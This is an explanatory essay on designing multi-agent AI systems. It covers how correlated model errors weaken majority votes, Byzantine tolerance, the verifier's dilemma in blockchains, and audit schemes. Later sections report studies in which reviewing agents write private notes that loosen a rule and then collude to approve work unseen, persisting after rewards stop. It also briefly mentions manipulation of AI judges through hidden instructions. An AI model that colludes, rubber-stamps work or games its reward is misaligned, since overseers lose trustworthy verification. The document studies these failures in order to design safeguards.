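In one game, three buyers and three sellers each name one price simultaneously. The market pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and a pair trades if the buyer offers at least what the seller asks. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6 per cent of the possible gains when they knew only how the others' values and costs ranked, but 64.1 per cent when they knew the exact figures. Grok 4.7's share fell from 97.4 to 62.1 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell by less than two percentage points.

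With exact figures, sellers of every model asked for larger markups over their costs, and buyers of nearly every model offered less. Suppose an item costs its seller $40 and is worth $100 to the buyer. If both name the same price between those figures, they trade and neither could gain by naming another price, so each such pair of prices is a Nash equilibrium. If the seller asks $80 and the buyer offers $60, they don't trade, though either could have gained $20 by naming the other's price. A mechanism with many equilibria can fail in this way even if every agent tries to maximise its payoff, as the theory assumes, because the agents may not settle on the same equilibrium.

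Models also differ in how hard they bargain. In another game, a buyer and a seller exchange up to six messages, and whoever starts also makes the last possible offer. If both know each other's figures, a rational starter can hold out for nearly all the gains, because a small gain is better for its partner than nothing. Grok 4.7 agents came close to this, with sellers taking 98.7 per cent of the gains when they started and 17.4 per cent when they did not. Claude Opus 5.5 agents divided the gains almost equally. Both models faced the same payoffs, so a designer could not have predicted both results from the payoffs alone.

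Other choices were plain mistakes. In 8.9 per cent of negotiations where Sonnet 5 did not know its partner's figures, it tried to accept an offer that would have left its own side worse off than no deal.

The strongest models make few such mistakes in games with clear rules. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated new two-player betting games so that models could not have memorised the solutions. The researchers solved 27 of the games exactly and had models play against the equilibrium strategy. Five leading models broke even on average, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra made a choice as good as any alternative in 99.1 per cent of its decisions.

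A player can break even against an equilibrium opponent without using the equilibrium strategy. In betting games, that strategy often involves choosing at random, so that an opponent cannot tell when the player is bluffing. The models seldom randomised as the equilibrium requires, and the strongest nearly always gave the same answer in the same situation. An opponent who knew this could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from the best models, so their predictability hardly matters in these games, but it would matter in a protocol like Halpern and Teague's, whose security depends on players tossing coins honestly. An agent in such a protocol should get its coin tosses from a separate program.

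Coordination among several agents is a different skill. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests 13 models in games played between copies of the same model. With two players, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above the Nash equilibrium in nearly all games. In larger teams with three possible actions, most models scored well below the equilibrium, but these tests excluded those two frontier models because of cost.

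### What a mechanism has to allow for

The theory can account for mistakes by giving each agent an error rate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines an agent as (*k*\*, ε)-rational if it correctly evaluates everything up to *k*\* steps ahead and has at most an ε probability of failing to choose the best strategy it can evaluate at that depth. Beyond that depth, it may do anything. *Treating autonomous agents as untrusted participants*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, raises the question of whether proofs of incentive compatibility need a similar term for agents that are confidently wrong.

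Such a term would reduce the number of cheats a protocol can tolerate, because an agent that breaks the rules by mistake, at a loss to itself, counts as Byzantine. In TRAP, the protocol that pays conspirators to betray each other, each member that might make such a mistake lowers the number of rational cheats the group can tolerate.

Agents that follow rules even when breaking them would bring a higher payoff make a system safer than the theory predicts, but rewards can undo this. In Cahyono's game, pairs of agents that were never rewarded did not collude in any episode, while pairs rewarded for accurate verdicts learned to break the rule together. A designer who adds a reward therefore has to check whether breaking a rule is the easiest way to earn it.

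After the reward stopped, every DeepSeek pair still broke the rule in every episode. A small error rate does not describe agents that persist in this way. A designer would have to count both members of each pair as Byzantine, which is more than any usual threshold allows. The operator of a pipeline can wipe its agents' memories or repair whatever made them break the rule. In an open market, nobody can make a stranger wipe an agent's memory, so some agents may keep acting on the old fees or fines after the market changes them.

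## Does a majority protect a pool whose agents share a model?

A designer who counts unreliable agents as Byzantine still has to estimate how many will fail at the same time. A seven-member protocol that meets the 3*f* + 1 bound works as long as no more than two members are faulty. Computers from different manufacturers seldom break down at the same time, but agents that run on one model have the same training, so an input that misleads one may mislead them all.

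### One shared cause

Suppose seven agents check whether a software update is safe. Each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the pool follows the majority, which is wrong when at least four agents are. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is

35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.0027

or 0.27 per cent. Now suppose half of each agent's errors come from one shared cause, such as misleading comments in the code. In 5 per cent of cases the cause is present and all seven agents are wrong. In the other 95 per cent, each agent errs independently about 5.3 per cent of the time, which keeps its overall error rate at 10 per cent. Four or more of these separate errors hardly ever coincide, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. The majority is now wrong in 5 per cent of cases, 18 times as often as before, although no agent has become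 less accurate.

| Number of agents | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, half of errors from one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 5.0% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

Increasing the pool from 7 agents to 21 makes a wrong majority about 2,000 times rarer if errors are independent. With the shared cause, the larger pool makes almost no difference, because the 14 new agents read the same misleading comments as the first 7.

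Real dependence is usually less abrupt than this. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) considers models whose errors depend partly on a hidden factor that they all share. As the number of models grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*e*)/√*ρ*)

where *e* is each model's error rate, *ρ* is the strength of the shared factor from 0 to 1, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *e* at 10 per cent and *ρ* at 0.5, the limit is 3.5 per cent, however many models vote.

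### How often models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

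More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This may be partly because strong models mainly miss questions that are misleading or have a mistake in the answer key. Even so, replacing weak agents with better ones should reduce the number of errors without making them more independent.

These figures show whether two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. For a vote, it also matters how often they are wrong on the same question. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

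Kohli converts the result into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

votes. Nine judges with independent errors are worth nine votes, and nine that always err together are worth one. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.2 votes. At that level, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. (In the example of the software update, the correlation is 0.47 and the seven agents are worth 1.8 votes, so the example is only a little worse than what Kohli measured.)

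Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent accuracy by majority vote. The actual panel reached 72.0 per cent, only slightly above the 71.8 per cent its best member reached alone. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks, because the shared answer was wrong on 29 of the 319 questions on which all the judges agreed.

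Judges with no shared flaw can still err together on hard questions. To allow for this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions on which people had disagreed about equally. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty of this kind explains little of the original 0.39. A more serious limitation is that many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with a narrow majority of annotators was not clearly wrong. But on another task, where the panel's accuracy was 89 per cent, it was still worth only 2.5 independent votes.

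Legal questions gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, lower than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions.

Voting still helps, though by far less than one would expect from the number of voters. By Kohli's error rates, the average judge was right on 67.5 per cent of questions, so the vote gained 4.5 percentage points over a judge chosen at random. A designer without an answer key may not know which model is best, and voting avoids the risk of relying on the worst one.

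### Agreement among agents

A vote also has to finish. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents a simple consensus task. Each honest agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent proposes a number, explains it to the others, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it. No agent has a reason to prefer one number over another.

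If no agent is faulty, an ordinary program can solve this in one round, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number. The agents succeeded in only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs without a Byzantine member. The success rate was 67.4 per cent for the larger model, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8 per cent for the smaller, Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of sixteen. Warning the agents that Byzantine members might be present, when none were, cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

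Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones. Success fell sharply, even though the attackers had to send everyone the same message and so could not equivocate. In most failures the groups ran out of time, and they rarely settled on an invalid number. Computer scientists call running out of time a loss of liveness, as opposed to a loss of safety, in which the group accepts a wrong result. A delay may be all an attacker wants if the vote is on an urgent security patch, because the flaw stays open in the meantime.

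The experiment used two small models from one family and only one kind of attacker. Stronger agents may do better, although Paliskara and colleagues also saw frontier agents stall as their teams grew. A designer can avoid much of the problem by having ordinary software count votes and enforce deadlines, and asking the agents only for their judgement. The software will still record the wrong result if that judgement is wrong for a shared reason.

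Agents can sometimes improve on a plain vote by checking each other's answers. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, count an agent as Byzantine if it attacks the group or if it follows the protocol but gives wrong answers. In their method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers, discards a fixed number of the lowest ones that score below its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer. An earlier method relied on each agent's self-reported confidence instead.

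They tested both methods on groups with four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker that always claimed complete confidence. When all seven could communicate, the strong agents' accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 81 to 50 per cent with self-reported confidence, but only from 81 to 78 per cent when agents did their own scoring. On common-sense questions, it fell from 85 to 17 per cent with self-reported confidence and from 83 to 82 per cent when agents did their own scoring, though there were only 30 of these questions.

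The method works well against one confident liar. But it depends on agents recognising a good answer, and agents that share a model also share its weaknesses. If every agent has the same misconception, each will score the shared wrong answer highly and may discard the correct one as the worst in the group.

### When few members hold the decisive evidence

A majority can also be wrong even when every agent reasons sensibly from what it knows. In an experiment by Anthropic, groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring someone or buying property. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option. Individual agents also held facts that no other agent had, and these were enough to show that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

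Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85 per cent of episodes. Groups of the other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent, which is worse than choosing at random. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence. The groups failed because agents did not mention what only they knew, or did not insist on it once the others seemed to agree. Four votes based on the same shared facts amount to one piece of evidence, and a group cannot distinguish them from four independent votes by changing the voting threshold.

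Giving more weight to a lone dissenter would help in this experiment but could hurt in others. In another Anthropic test, agents chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so an agent could find the liar by noticing contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Agents that readily believed any single source would do even worse.

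### Copies that change strategy together

The discussion so far has assumed that agents try to give the right answer. Shared models cause another problem when a pool relies on payments to make its members follow the rules. The usual test of such payments is whether following the rules is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but copies of one model in the same situation are likely to change strategy together.

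Suppose the seven agents checking software updates each earn $1 when their verdict matches the majority's. An update is unsafe, and each agent can report this or approve it anyway:

| Own verdict | Other six report the truth | Other six approve |
|---|---|---|
| Report the truth | $1 | $0 |
| Approve | $0 | $1 |

Reporting the truth is a Nash equilibrium here, as it was for the shopkeepers who earned a coin for matching the majority. But if a phrase in the update's description persuades one agent to approve, its six copies read the same phrase and approve too. The pool moves straight from the top left of the table to the bottom right, where everyone still earns $1. No agent suffers the loss that was supposed to deter it, even though the agents have not exchanged a message.

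The *k*-resilience condition of Abraham and colleagues fits this case better, because it covers groups of up to *k* participants that change strategy together, whether by plan or because they think alike. A designer should therefore set *k* to at least the number of agents that run on the same model. If all the agents run on one model, *k* is the size of the pool, and a reward for agreeing with the majority gives no protection.

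Anthropic's experiments show that copies of a model can make very similar choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another test, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and, with no other way to coordinate, flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. One agent doing this might have finished its jobs sooner, but together the agents made the system almost useless.

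In principle, similarity could also help. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players might earn $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns $5 and its victim nothing. A player that takes the other's choice as given will defect. A player that knows it faces a copy, and expects the copy to make the same choice, will compare only $3 with $1 and cooperate. In a repeated version of the game, however, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which reduced their own rewards.

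*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) studied how well models match each other's choices without communicating. People who have to name the same number between 1 and 100 often succeed by choosing one that stands out, such as 1, 50 or 100. Game theorists call such a choice a focal point. Focal points explain how players settle on one of many Nash equilibria when their payoffs don't favor any of them.

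Aharon and colleagues used 28 questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One asks the player to choose among five years, and another among five prizes. In one version, both players score only if they choose the same option. In another, each player picks an option and scores regardless of the other's choice. The index in the table is 1 when choices match about as often as random choices would, and higher when they match more often.

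| Task | People | Llama family | Qwen family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, trying to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, just picking | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Nottingham, trying to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, just picking | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |

People match each other about as well as the models do when they try to, but when they just pick an answer, people's choices scatter while the models' hardly do. On a question with five options, an index of 2.21 means two answers match 44 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for an index of 1.20. So members of a model family tend to act alike even when they have no reason to. They also matched each other more often than models from different families did.

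Choosing the same year from a list is harmless, so the experiment does not show that agents would converge on breaking a rule. But the models often chose the first option, sometimes because they expected another model to do the same. A simple precaution would be to show each agent the options in a different order, so that this habit leads copies to different choices.

### What mixing models achieves

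If copies of a model are wrong together and change strategy together, a designer can use different models instead, but their errors may still be correlated. Identical copies that read the same input and use no randomness are worth one vote. Kohli's nine judges, drawn from seven model families, were worth 2.2 independent votes. If every pair's errors were as weakly correlated as those of the least correlated pair, at 0.16, nine judges would be worth 3.9.

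Kim and colleagues found that, in their larger set, two models with different makers and architectures chose the same wrong answer about 40 per cent of the time. A shared maker added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture added 7.6. Mixing makers and architectures removes those increases, but the remaining 40 per cent is three times the rate expected by chance.

Mixing models is more effective against faults that belong to one model, such as a bad update or an attack that works on only that model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees make AI judges harder to manipulate through instructions hidden in their input. A committee under attack still reaches the right verdict if most of its members do. The paper's formula for how often committees are right assumes that members err independently, so it is too optimistic for most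 real committees.

For faults of this kind, the designer can limit how many agents run on each model, so that one model's failure stays within the Byzantine threshold. A protocol for seven agents tolerates two faulty ones, so no model should run more than two agents, which requires at least four models. With only three models, one would have to run at least three agents, and its failure alone would exceed the limit.

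He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, propose a voting rule that accounts for correlation between agents. Their system decides whether AI agents may change a company's cloud infrastructure. In one of their scenarios, an agent short of disk space misunderstands the label "active" on a folder of backups and proposes to delete the only copies from which the company could restore its database. An ordinary consensus protocol would make every machine carry out the deletion consistently. He and Yu add a panel of agents that judges the proposal first.

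The system gives each proposal a risk score *R*, which rises with the amount of infrastructure affected, the sensitivity of the data, the difficulty of undoing the change and gaps in the evidence. It then selects a panel in which every pair of members *i* and *j* satisfies

*ρ*ᵢⱼ ≤ *ε*(*R*)

Here *ρ*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between the two members' past errors on similar proposals, and the limit *ε* becomes stricter as the risk rises. Unless there is good evidence to the contrary, the system assumes a high correlation, up to 1, between agents from the same model family. It also limits how many members may share a model family or a role, such as security auditor or database administrator. If no panel meets these conditions, the system rejects the proposal or refers it elsewhere.

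The system weights each approval by the member's authority in the field, *w*, times a confidence score, *c*, that it calculates from the member's record. The proposal passes if the sum of *w* × *c* over all approvals reaches a threshold that also rises with the risk. A confident rejection by a member in certain roles blocks the proposal outright.

In tests based on 500 scenarios, a panel with a limit on correlation reduced approvals of unsafe changes from 18.5 per cent with a single agent to 0.3 per cent. The typical delay was between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the limit on correlation, since the panel also had more members, specialised roles and vetoes.

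Agents can also meet a limit on pairwise correlation and still share a rare cause of failure. In the example of seven agents that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, suppose a shared cause makes them all fail in 1 per cent of cases. The correlation between any two is only 0.09, yet the majority is wrong in 1.2 per cent of cases, compared with 0.27 per cent if the agents failed independently. He and Yu describe a more cautious calculation that assumes the worst pattern of joint failures consistent with the pairwise figures, but leave it for future work. Past errors are also a poor guide to an attack that none of the agents has faced before.

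He and Yu accept that correlation remains between model families, which may share training sources, benchmarks and ways of following prompts. Agents in a pool often also receive the same instructions and documents, which are further shared causes of correlation. Aharon and colleagues found that asking models to consider local culture made even a mixed group converge more on the Nottingham questions.

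Different brand names do not prove that two models are different. Kim and colleagues found one pair, from Google and the company Writer, that chose the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. The operator of a pipeline can measure such overlaps before choosing its models, but the designer of an open market may not know which model a stranger's agent runs on. Seven operators may all have chosen the most popular one.

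A check that does not depend on a language model's judgement can add evidence that another model cannot. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that consensus will not make answers reliable, so reliability has to come from better individual models or from grounding answers in outside sources. For a software update, the equivalent of consulting an outside source is to install the update on an isolated machine and record what it does, because misleading comments in the code do not affect the result.

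## What reason does an agent have to check another's work?

Testing an update by installing it on an isolated machine takes time and computing power. If updates are nearly always safe, an agent that approves them unseen gives almost the same verdicts as one that tests each one, with less work. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) found this problem in cryptocurrencies and named it the verifier's dilemma. Checking takes effort and seldom benefits the checker when others are usually right, but if everyone therefore stops checking, nobody notices the errors that do occur.

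### Why miners skip the check

Before Ethereum moved to proof of stake, its miners earned new coins by being first to solve a puzzle. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, explain that the miner who added a transaction to the chain also collected a fee, while all the others were supposed to check it without pay. Checking a simple payment takes hardly any time. But an Ethereum transaction can run a long program, and a miner who reran it fell behind in the race for the next block.

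A miner who builds on a block without checking it risks having the other miners reject that block. The size of the risk depends on what the others do. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) points out that if they also build on the block without checking it, the block stays in the chain, and a miner who did check it has gained nothing.

Let *c* be the cost of a check, *e* the probability that the work contains an error, and *B* what the checker gains by catching one, including any loss it avoids. Checking pays when

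*e* × *B* ≥ *c*

Suppose a miner earns $1,000 a day and checking takes 1 per cent of the mining time, which costs $10 a day. If an invalid block turns up one day in 1,000, and building on it would waste a whole day's work, checking saves an average of $1 a day. To break even, the miner would have to encounter an invalid block every 100 days. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) notes that larger blocks weaken the incentive to check because they contain more transactions.

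Teutsch and Reitwießner blame the dilemma for a split in Bitcoin's chain on 4 July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the whole network. A consensus protocol does not prevent this kind of failure. It makes the miners agree on one record, but if they have not checked the transactions, that record may break the rules.

The error rate *e* also depends on how much work is checked. Suppose a worker can gain $10 by handing in made-up results, but loses both that gain and a $90 deposit if someone checks them. A checker spends $1 on each check and earns $500 for catching a fake. If checkers look at everything, the worker never cheats, so the checkers earn nothing and stop. Once they stop, cheating pays again. In the only Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour, the worker cheats one time in 500 and the checkers look at 10 per cent of the work.

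If the designer now raises the deposit to $190, the worker still cheats one time in 500. The checkers look at only 5 per cent of the work, because that is now enough to keep the worker indifferent between cheating and working honestly. So when checking is voluntary, a larger deposit leads the checkers to check less, and slightly more fakes get through. A larger prize or a cheaper check reduces cheating, but neither eliminates it, because nobody would check if there were no fakes.

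### Planted errors with a prize

Teutsch and Reitwießner designed Truebit, a system for buying computations from strangers through Ethereum, to give verifiers a reason to check even when workers are reliable. They rule out paying verifiers just for checking, because a verifier could take the money without looking. Paying them only for the errors they find also fails if there are hardly any. Truebit therefore offers a prize for finding errors and forces workers to submit a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks, so that there are errors to find.

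A task goes through these steps:

1. A customer posts the task, the worker's pay, and a tax that goes into a jackpot fund.
2. A lottery picks a worker, who has already put down a deposit and published the digital fingerprint of a secret random number. The worker computes the correct answer, makes up a wrong one, and publishes the fingerprints of both.
3. The next Ethereum block appears. Its fingerprint, which nobody could predict, combines with the secret number to determine whether the worker must submit the wrong answer. Only the worker knows the secret number, so nobody else can tell.
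4. Verifiers do the task themselves and commit to challenging the answer or leaving it alone.
5. The worker reveals the secret number. If it forced the error, the challengers share the jackpot and the worker hands over the correct answer, so the customer still gets what they paid for.

If a verifier challenges an answer and no error was forced, the two sides have to settle who is right. Rerunning the whole task on Ethereum would be too expensive, so the worker publishes fingerprints of the computation at evenly spaced points, and the challenger names the first one that differs from their own. They then repeat this within the interval before that point. With ten points per round, six rounds narrow a computation of a million steps to one step, which Ethereum's miners can check at almost no cost. The loser forfeits their deposit, which discourages false alarms.

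A verifier who spends $1 checking each task and finds a planted error once in 1,000 tasks needs a prize of at least $1,000 to cover the cost of checking. Teutsch and Reitwießner expect the worker to claim a share too, which would halve the verifier's payout and raise the necessary jackpot to $2,000. Each of *k* challengers gets the jackpot divided by 2^(*k* − 1), so two get half each and three get a quarter each. A verifier therefore gains nothing by challenging under several names. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate the tax at 5 to 50 times the cost of the task.

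The rule for sharing the jackpot makes sabotage possible. An attacker who finds a planted error can challenge it under a hundred names, which wipes out the prize for everyone. If other verifiers then leave, the attacker can submit a false answer that nobody will check. The proposed defence is for verifiers to pick tasks at random, regardless of what happened before. If each task has five legitimate verifiers on average, the chance that a particular task has none is about 0.7 per cent.

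Truebit does not need honest participants, but it does need miners who rule correctly on single steps, verifiers who want the prize, and planted errors that look like real ones. Teutsch and Reitwießner also concede that no internal penalty can deter everyone, because penalties must be set without knowing what a false answer is worth to someone outside the system. Ford and Böhme raise the same objection.

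### Fines and trap blocks

Truebit needs only one attentive verifier, but a protocol where members vote on each block needs a whole quorum to check. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina, 2024) studies such a protocol. One member proposes a block, the others are supposed to check it and endorse it if it is valid, and the group accepts it once it has enough endorsements. Every endorser of an accepted block earns a reward *r*. Checking costs *c*, and if the group accepts an invalid block, every member suffers a large loss *L*.

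The loss far exceeds the cost of checking, but it does not make anyone check. When most members are honest, valid blocks pass and invalid ones fail whatever one member does. For each valid block, a member then earns *r* if it endorses without checking and *r* − *c* if it checks first. Checking is an equilibrium only if the Byzantine members are exactly one vote short of a quorum, so that a single careless endorsement would let an invalid block through. One more Byzantine member would then break the system. Reynouard and colleagues see a conflict between the two fields here, because engineers try to ensure that no single member can decide the outcome, while a rational member will check only if its vote might decide it.

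To analyse remedies, they define a BAR Nash equilibrium, in which each rational member's strategy is the best available to it, given that the honest members follow the protocol, the other rational members keep their strategies, and the Byzantine members do whatever hurts it most. This condition is weaker than the (*k*,*t*)-robustness of Abraham and colleagues, which also rules out joint deviations and requires the strategy to be best whatever the Byzantine members do. A BAR Nash equilibrium therefore exists in many games where a robust one does not. It is "globally stable" if it holds for any number of Byzantine and rational members up to stated limits, so the designer does not have to know the exact numbers.

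Their first remedy is to fine a member *F* for endorsing an invalid block, with the member's own signature as proof. This works as long as some members propose invalid blocks. If all the proposers are honest, no one is ever fined, and endorsing blocks without checking them is again the better choice.

The second remedy adds trap blocks, an idea that Reynouard and colleagues took from Truebit. A proposer occasionally draws a secret right to propose an invalid block, waits to see who endorses it, and later reveals the draw. The proposer gets the usual reward and the endorsers pay the fine. If *p* is the probability of a trap, checking beats blind endorsement whenever

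*p* > (*r* + *c*)/*F*

With a reward of $1, a checking cost of 10 cents and a fine of $1,100, slightly more than one proposal in 1,000 has to be a trap. If agents who endorse blocks without checking never profited from invalid ones, the expected fine would only have to exceed the checking cost *c*. It has to exceed *c* + *r* because these agents can also collect the reward *r* when a block is invalid.

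With both remedies, honest checking is a globally stable equilibrium as long as the Byzantine members are too few to block valid blocks, and blind endorsement is not an equilibrium. Doing nothing can still be an equilibrium, because nobody earns a reward when the others do not endorse. Reynouard and colleagues advise against fining inactivity because it looks the same as a network fault.

The result assumes that members decide separately. Several of them could let one member check and tell the rest, which saves most of the cost but leaves them all exposed if that member lies. Paying part of the fine to whoever reports an offender would break up such a group in a single round. In repeated rounds, however, the group can punish a member that reports the others by excluding it from later savings, according to the conference version by Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki (2024). The same version considers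 whether rational members could punish free-riders themselves, without fines, by holding up the chain for several blocks. But Byzantine members could trigger that punishment at will by posing as free-riders.

### When the work is an AI's answer

Bitcoin has little trouble with payments because its puzzles take enormous effort to solve but only one calculation to check. In *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, Lin and Zhang (2026) note that checking an AI model's answer, by contrast, takes about as much work as producing it, and that two honest runs of the same model on different hardware may give different answers. These differences also make it harder to use Truebit's way of settling disputes, which depends on both sides getting identical results at every step.

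Lin and Zhang propose a market in which owners of idle computers run AI models for strangers. These workers might cheat by substituting a smaller model, so the market holds back their pay for seven days and audits a few finished jobs at random. A worker caught cheating loses all the pay it is still owed. A worker that does 2,000 jobs a day is owed 14,000 payments, while cheating on one job saves it at most one payment. If an audit catches 90 per cent of cheats, auditing one job in 12,600 is enough to make cheating unprofitable. Lin and Zhang double this rate for safety, which gives about 0.32 audits per worker per day, however many jobs the worker does.

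False alarms set the limit, because an honest worker whom an audit wrongly flags also loses a week's pay. If honest workers will accept losing 1 per cent of their income this way, the audit can wrongly flag at most 0.9 per cent of the honest jobs it examines. If it wrongly flags more than that, no audit rate will both deter cheating and keep honest workers. Holding back pay for longer does not help, because each false alarm would then take more pay from an honest worker.

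These audits replace voluntary checking, but the scheme assumes that the auditors do their job and do not collude with the workers. *VeriLLM* (2025) deals with a lazy auditor that approves everything and relies on others to be careful. Each auditor must publish a fingerprint of its own run of the model before it learns which parts of the run it will have to reveal. An auditor that ran nothing cannot produce those parts afterwards, so it earns no reward and loses its stake. Audit jobs also look identical to ordinary ones, so a worker cannot save its effort for the audits. The fingerprint check proves that an auditor ran the model, but an agent that reviews code can run a model without looking for bugs.

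### How agents learn to approve work they have not seen

In *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction*, Shi and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents review each other's work over ten episodes. Cahyono later used the same game to test whether agents stop breaking a rule when the reward stops. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes Shi and colleagues' study and builds on it.

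An agent may accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete work log. Logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but the agents' messages can hold only about 1,000 characters in total, so an agent that obeys the rule must always reject the work. Each correct verdict earns both agents 10 points, and their instructions are to maximise their reward while complying with the rule.

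An agent that rejects its partner's work then learns whether the work was correct. With Qwen3.6-27B, the model that Luo and colleagues studied most closely, the work was correct in about 87 per cent of cases. An agent that follows the rule therefore usually reads that it "reached the wrong verdict" and earned nothing. At the end of the episode, it writes a private note on what to do better, which stays in its memory. After two such episodes, one agent noted that it should accept if its partner's answer matched its own, since the raw log could not be sent. It accepted in the third episode, and the feedback was usually favourable from then on.

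Across ten models, agents began to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6 per cent of the runs. Before they first did so, they nearly always wrote a note that loosened the rule, as 98 of 100 Qwen agents did. Qwen agents that had been rejecting work switched to accepting it in the next episode 63.8 per cent of the time after such a note, compared with 11.4 per cent after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2 per cent and zero.

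This problem differs from the miners' because an agent in the game has no way to check. It must either approve work without being able to justify the approval or reject it, which usually loses points. Both problems arise, though, because others are usually right. If *p* is the probability that the partner's work is correct, an agent without the log expects 10*p* points from accepting and 10(1 − *p*) from rejecting. When *p* is 87 per cent, that is 8.7 points against 1.3.

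More capable agents should therefore have a stronger incentive to approve work blindly. The results fit this only loosely. On ten of the task sequences, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, 91.5 per cent, and both agents accepted without seeing the log in 82 per cent of its episodes. But that rate was 85 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which solved fewer tasks than average, and only 14 per cent for Gemma 4 31B, which solved about an average number.

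### Why a penalty for mistakes has to keep growing

A designer might keep the reward for correct verdicts and add a penalty for accepting faulty work. Luo and colleagues work out how large it would have to be. Let a correct verdict earn 1 and an incorrect one −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting work that turns out to be wrong. An agent that cannot see the log then expects

accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ)

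reject: (1 − *p*) − *p*

Accepting pays better when the first line exceeds the second. Collecting the terms gives 4*p* − 2 > λ(1 − *p*), so to deter blind acceptance the penalty must be at least

λ = (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*)

| How often the partner is right | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |
| 99.9% | 1,996 |

The penalty needed grows without limit as *p*, the probability that the partner is right, approaches 1, because the agent incurs it only when the partner is wrong. A penalty of 12 set for today's agents will no longer work once they are right 95 per cent of the time. Luo and colleagues add that very large penalties for rare events make training unstable, and that *p* varies between tasks and changes while a model trains.

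Planted errors would reduce the necessary penalty by lowering *p*, the share of work that is correct. If agents are right 99 per cent of the time and the designer spoils a tenth of the work at random, *p* falls to 89.1 per cent and the penalty falls from 196 to about 14. This would give agents a reason to check in a pool where they can, but in Shi and colleagues' game they cannot find the planted errors, so it would only make rejecting more attractive.

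### Rewarding the evidence

PROVE, the training method that Luo and colleagues propose, takes the partner's accuracy out of the calculation. During training, it scores each verdict by whether the complete log arrived:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, work is correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log arrived, work is wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

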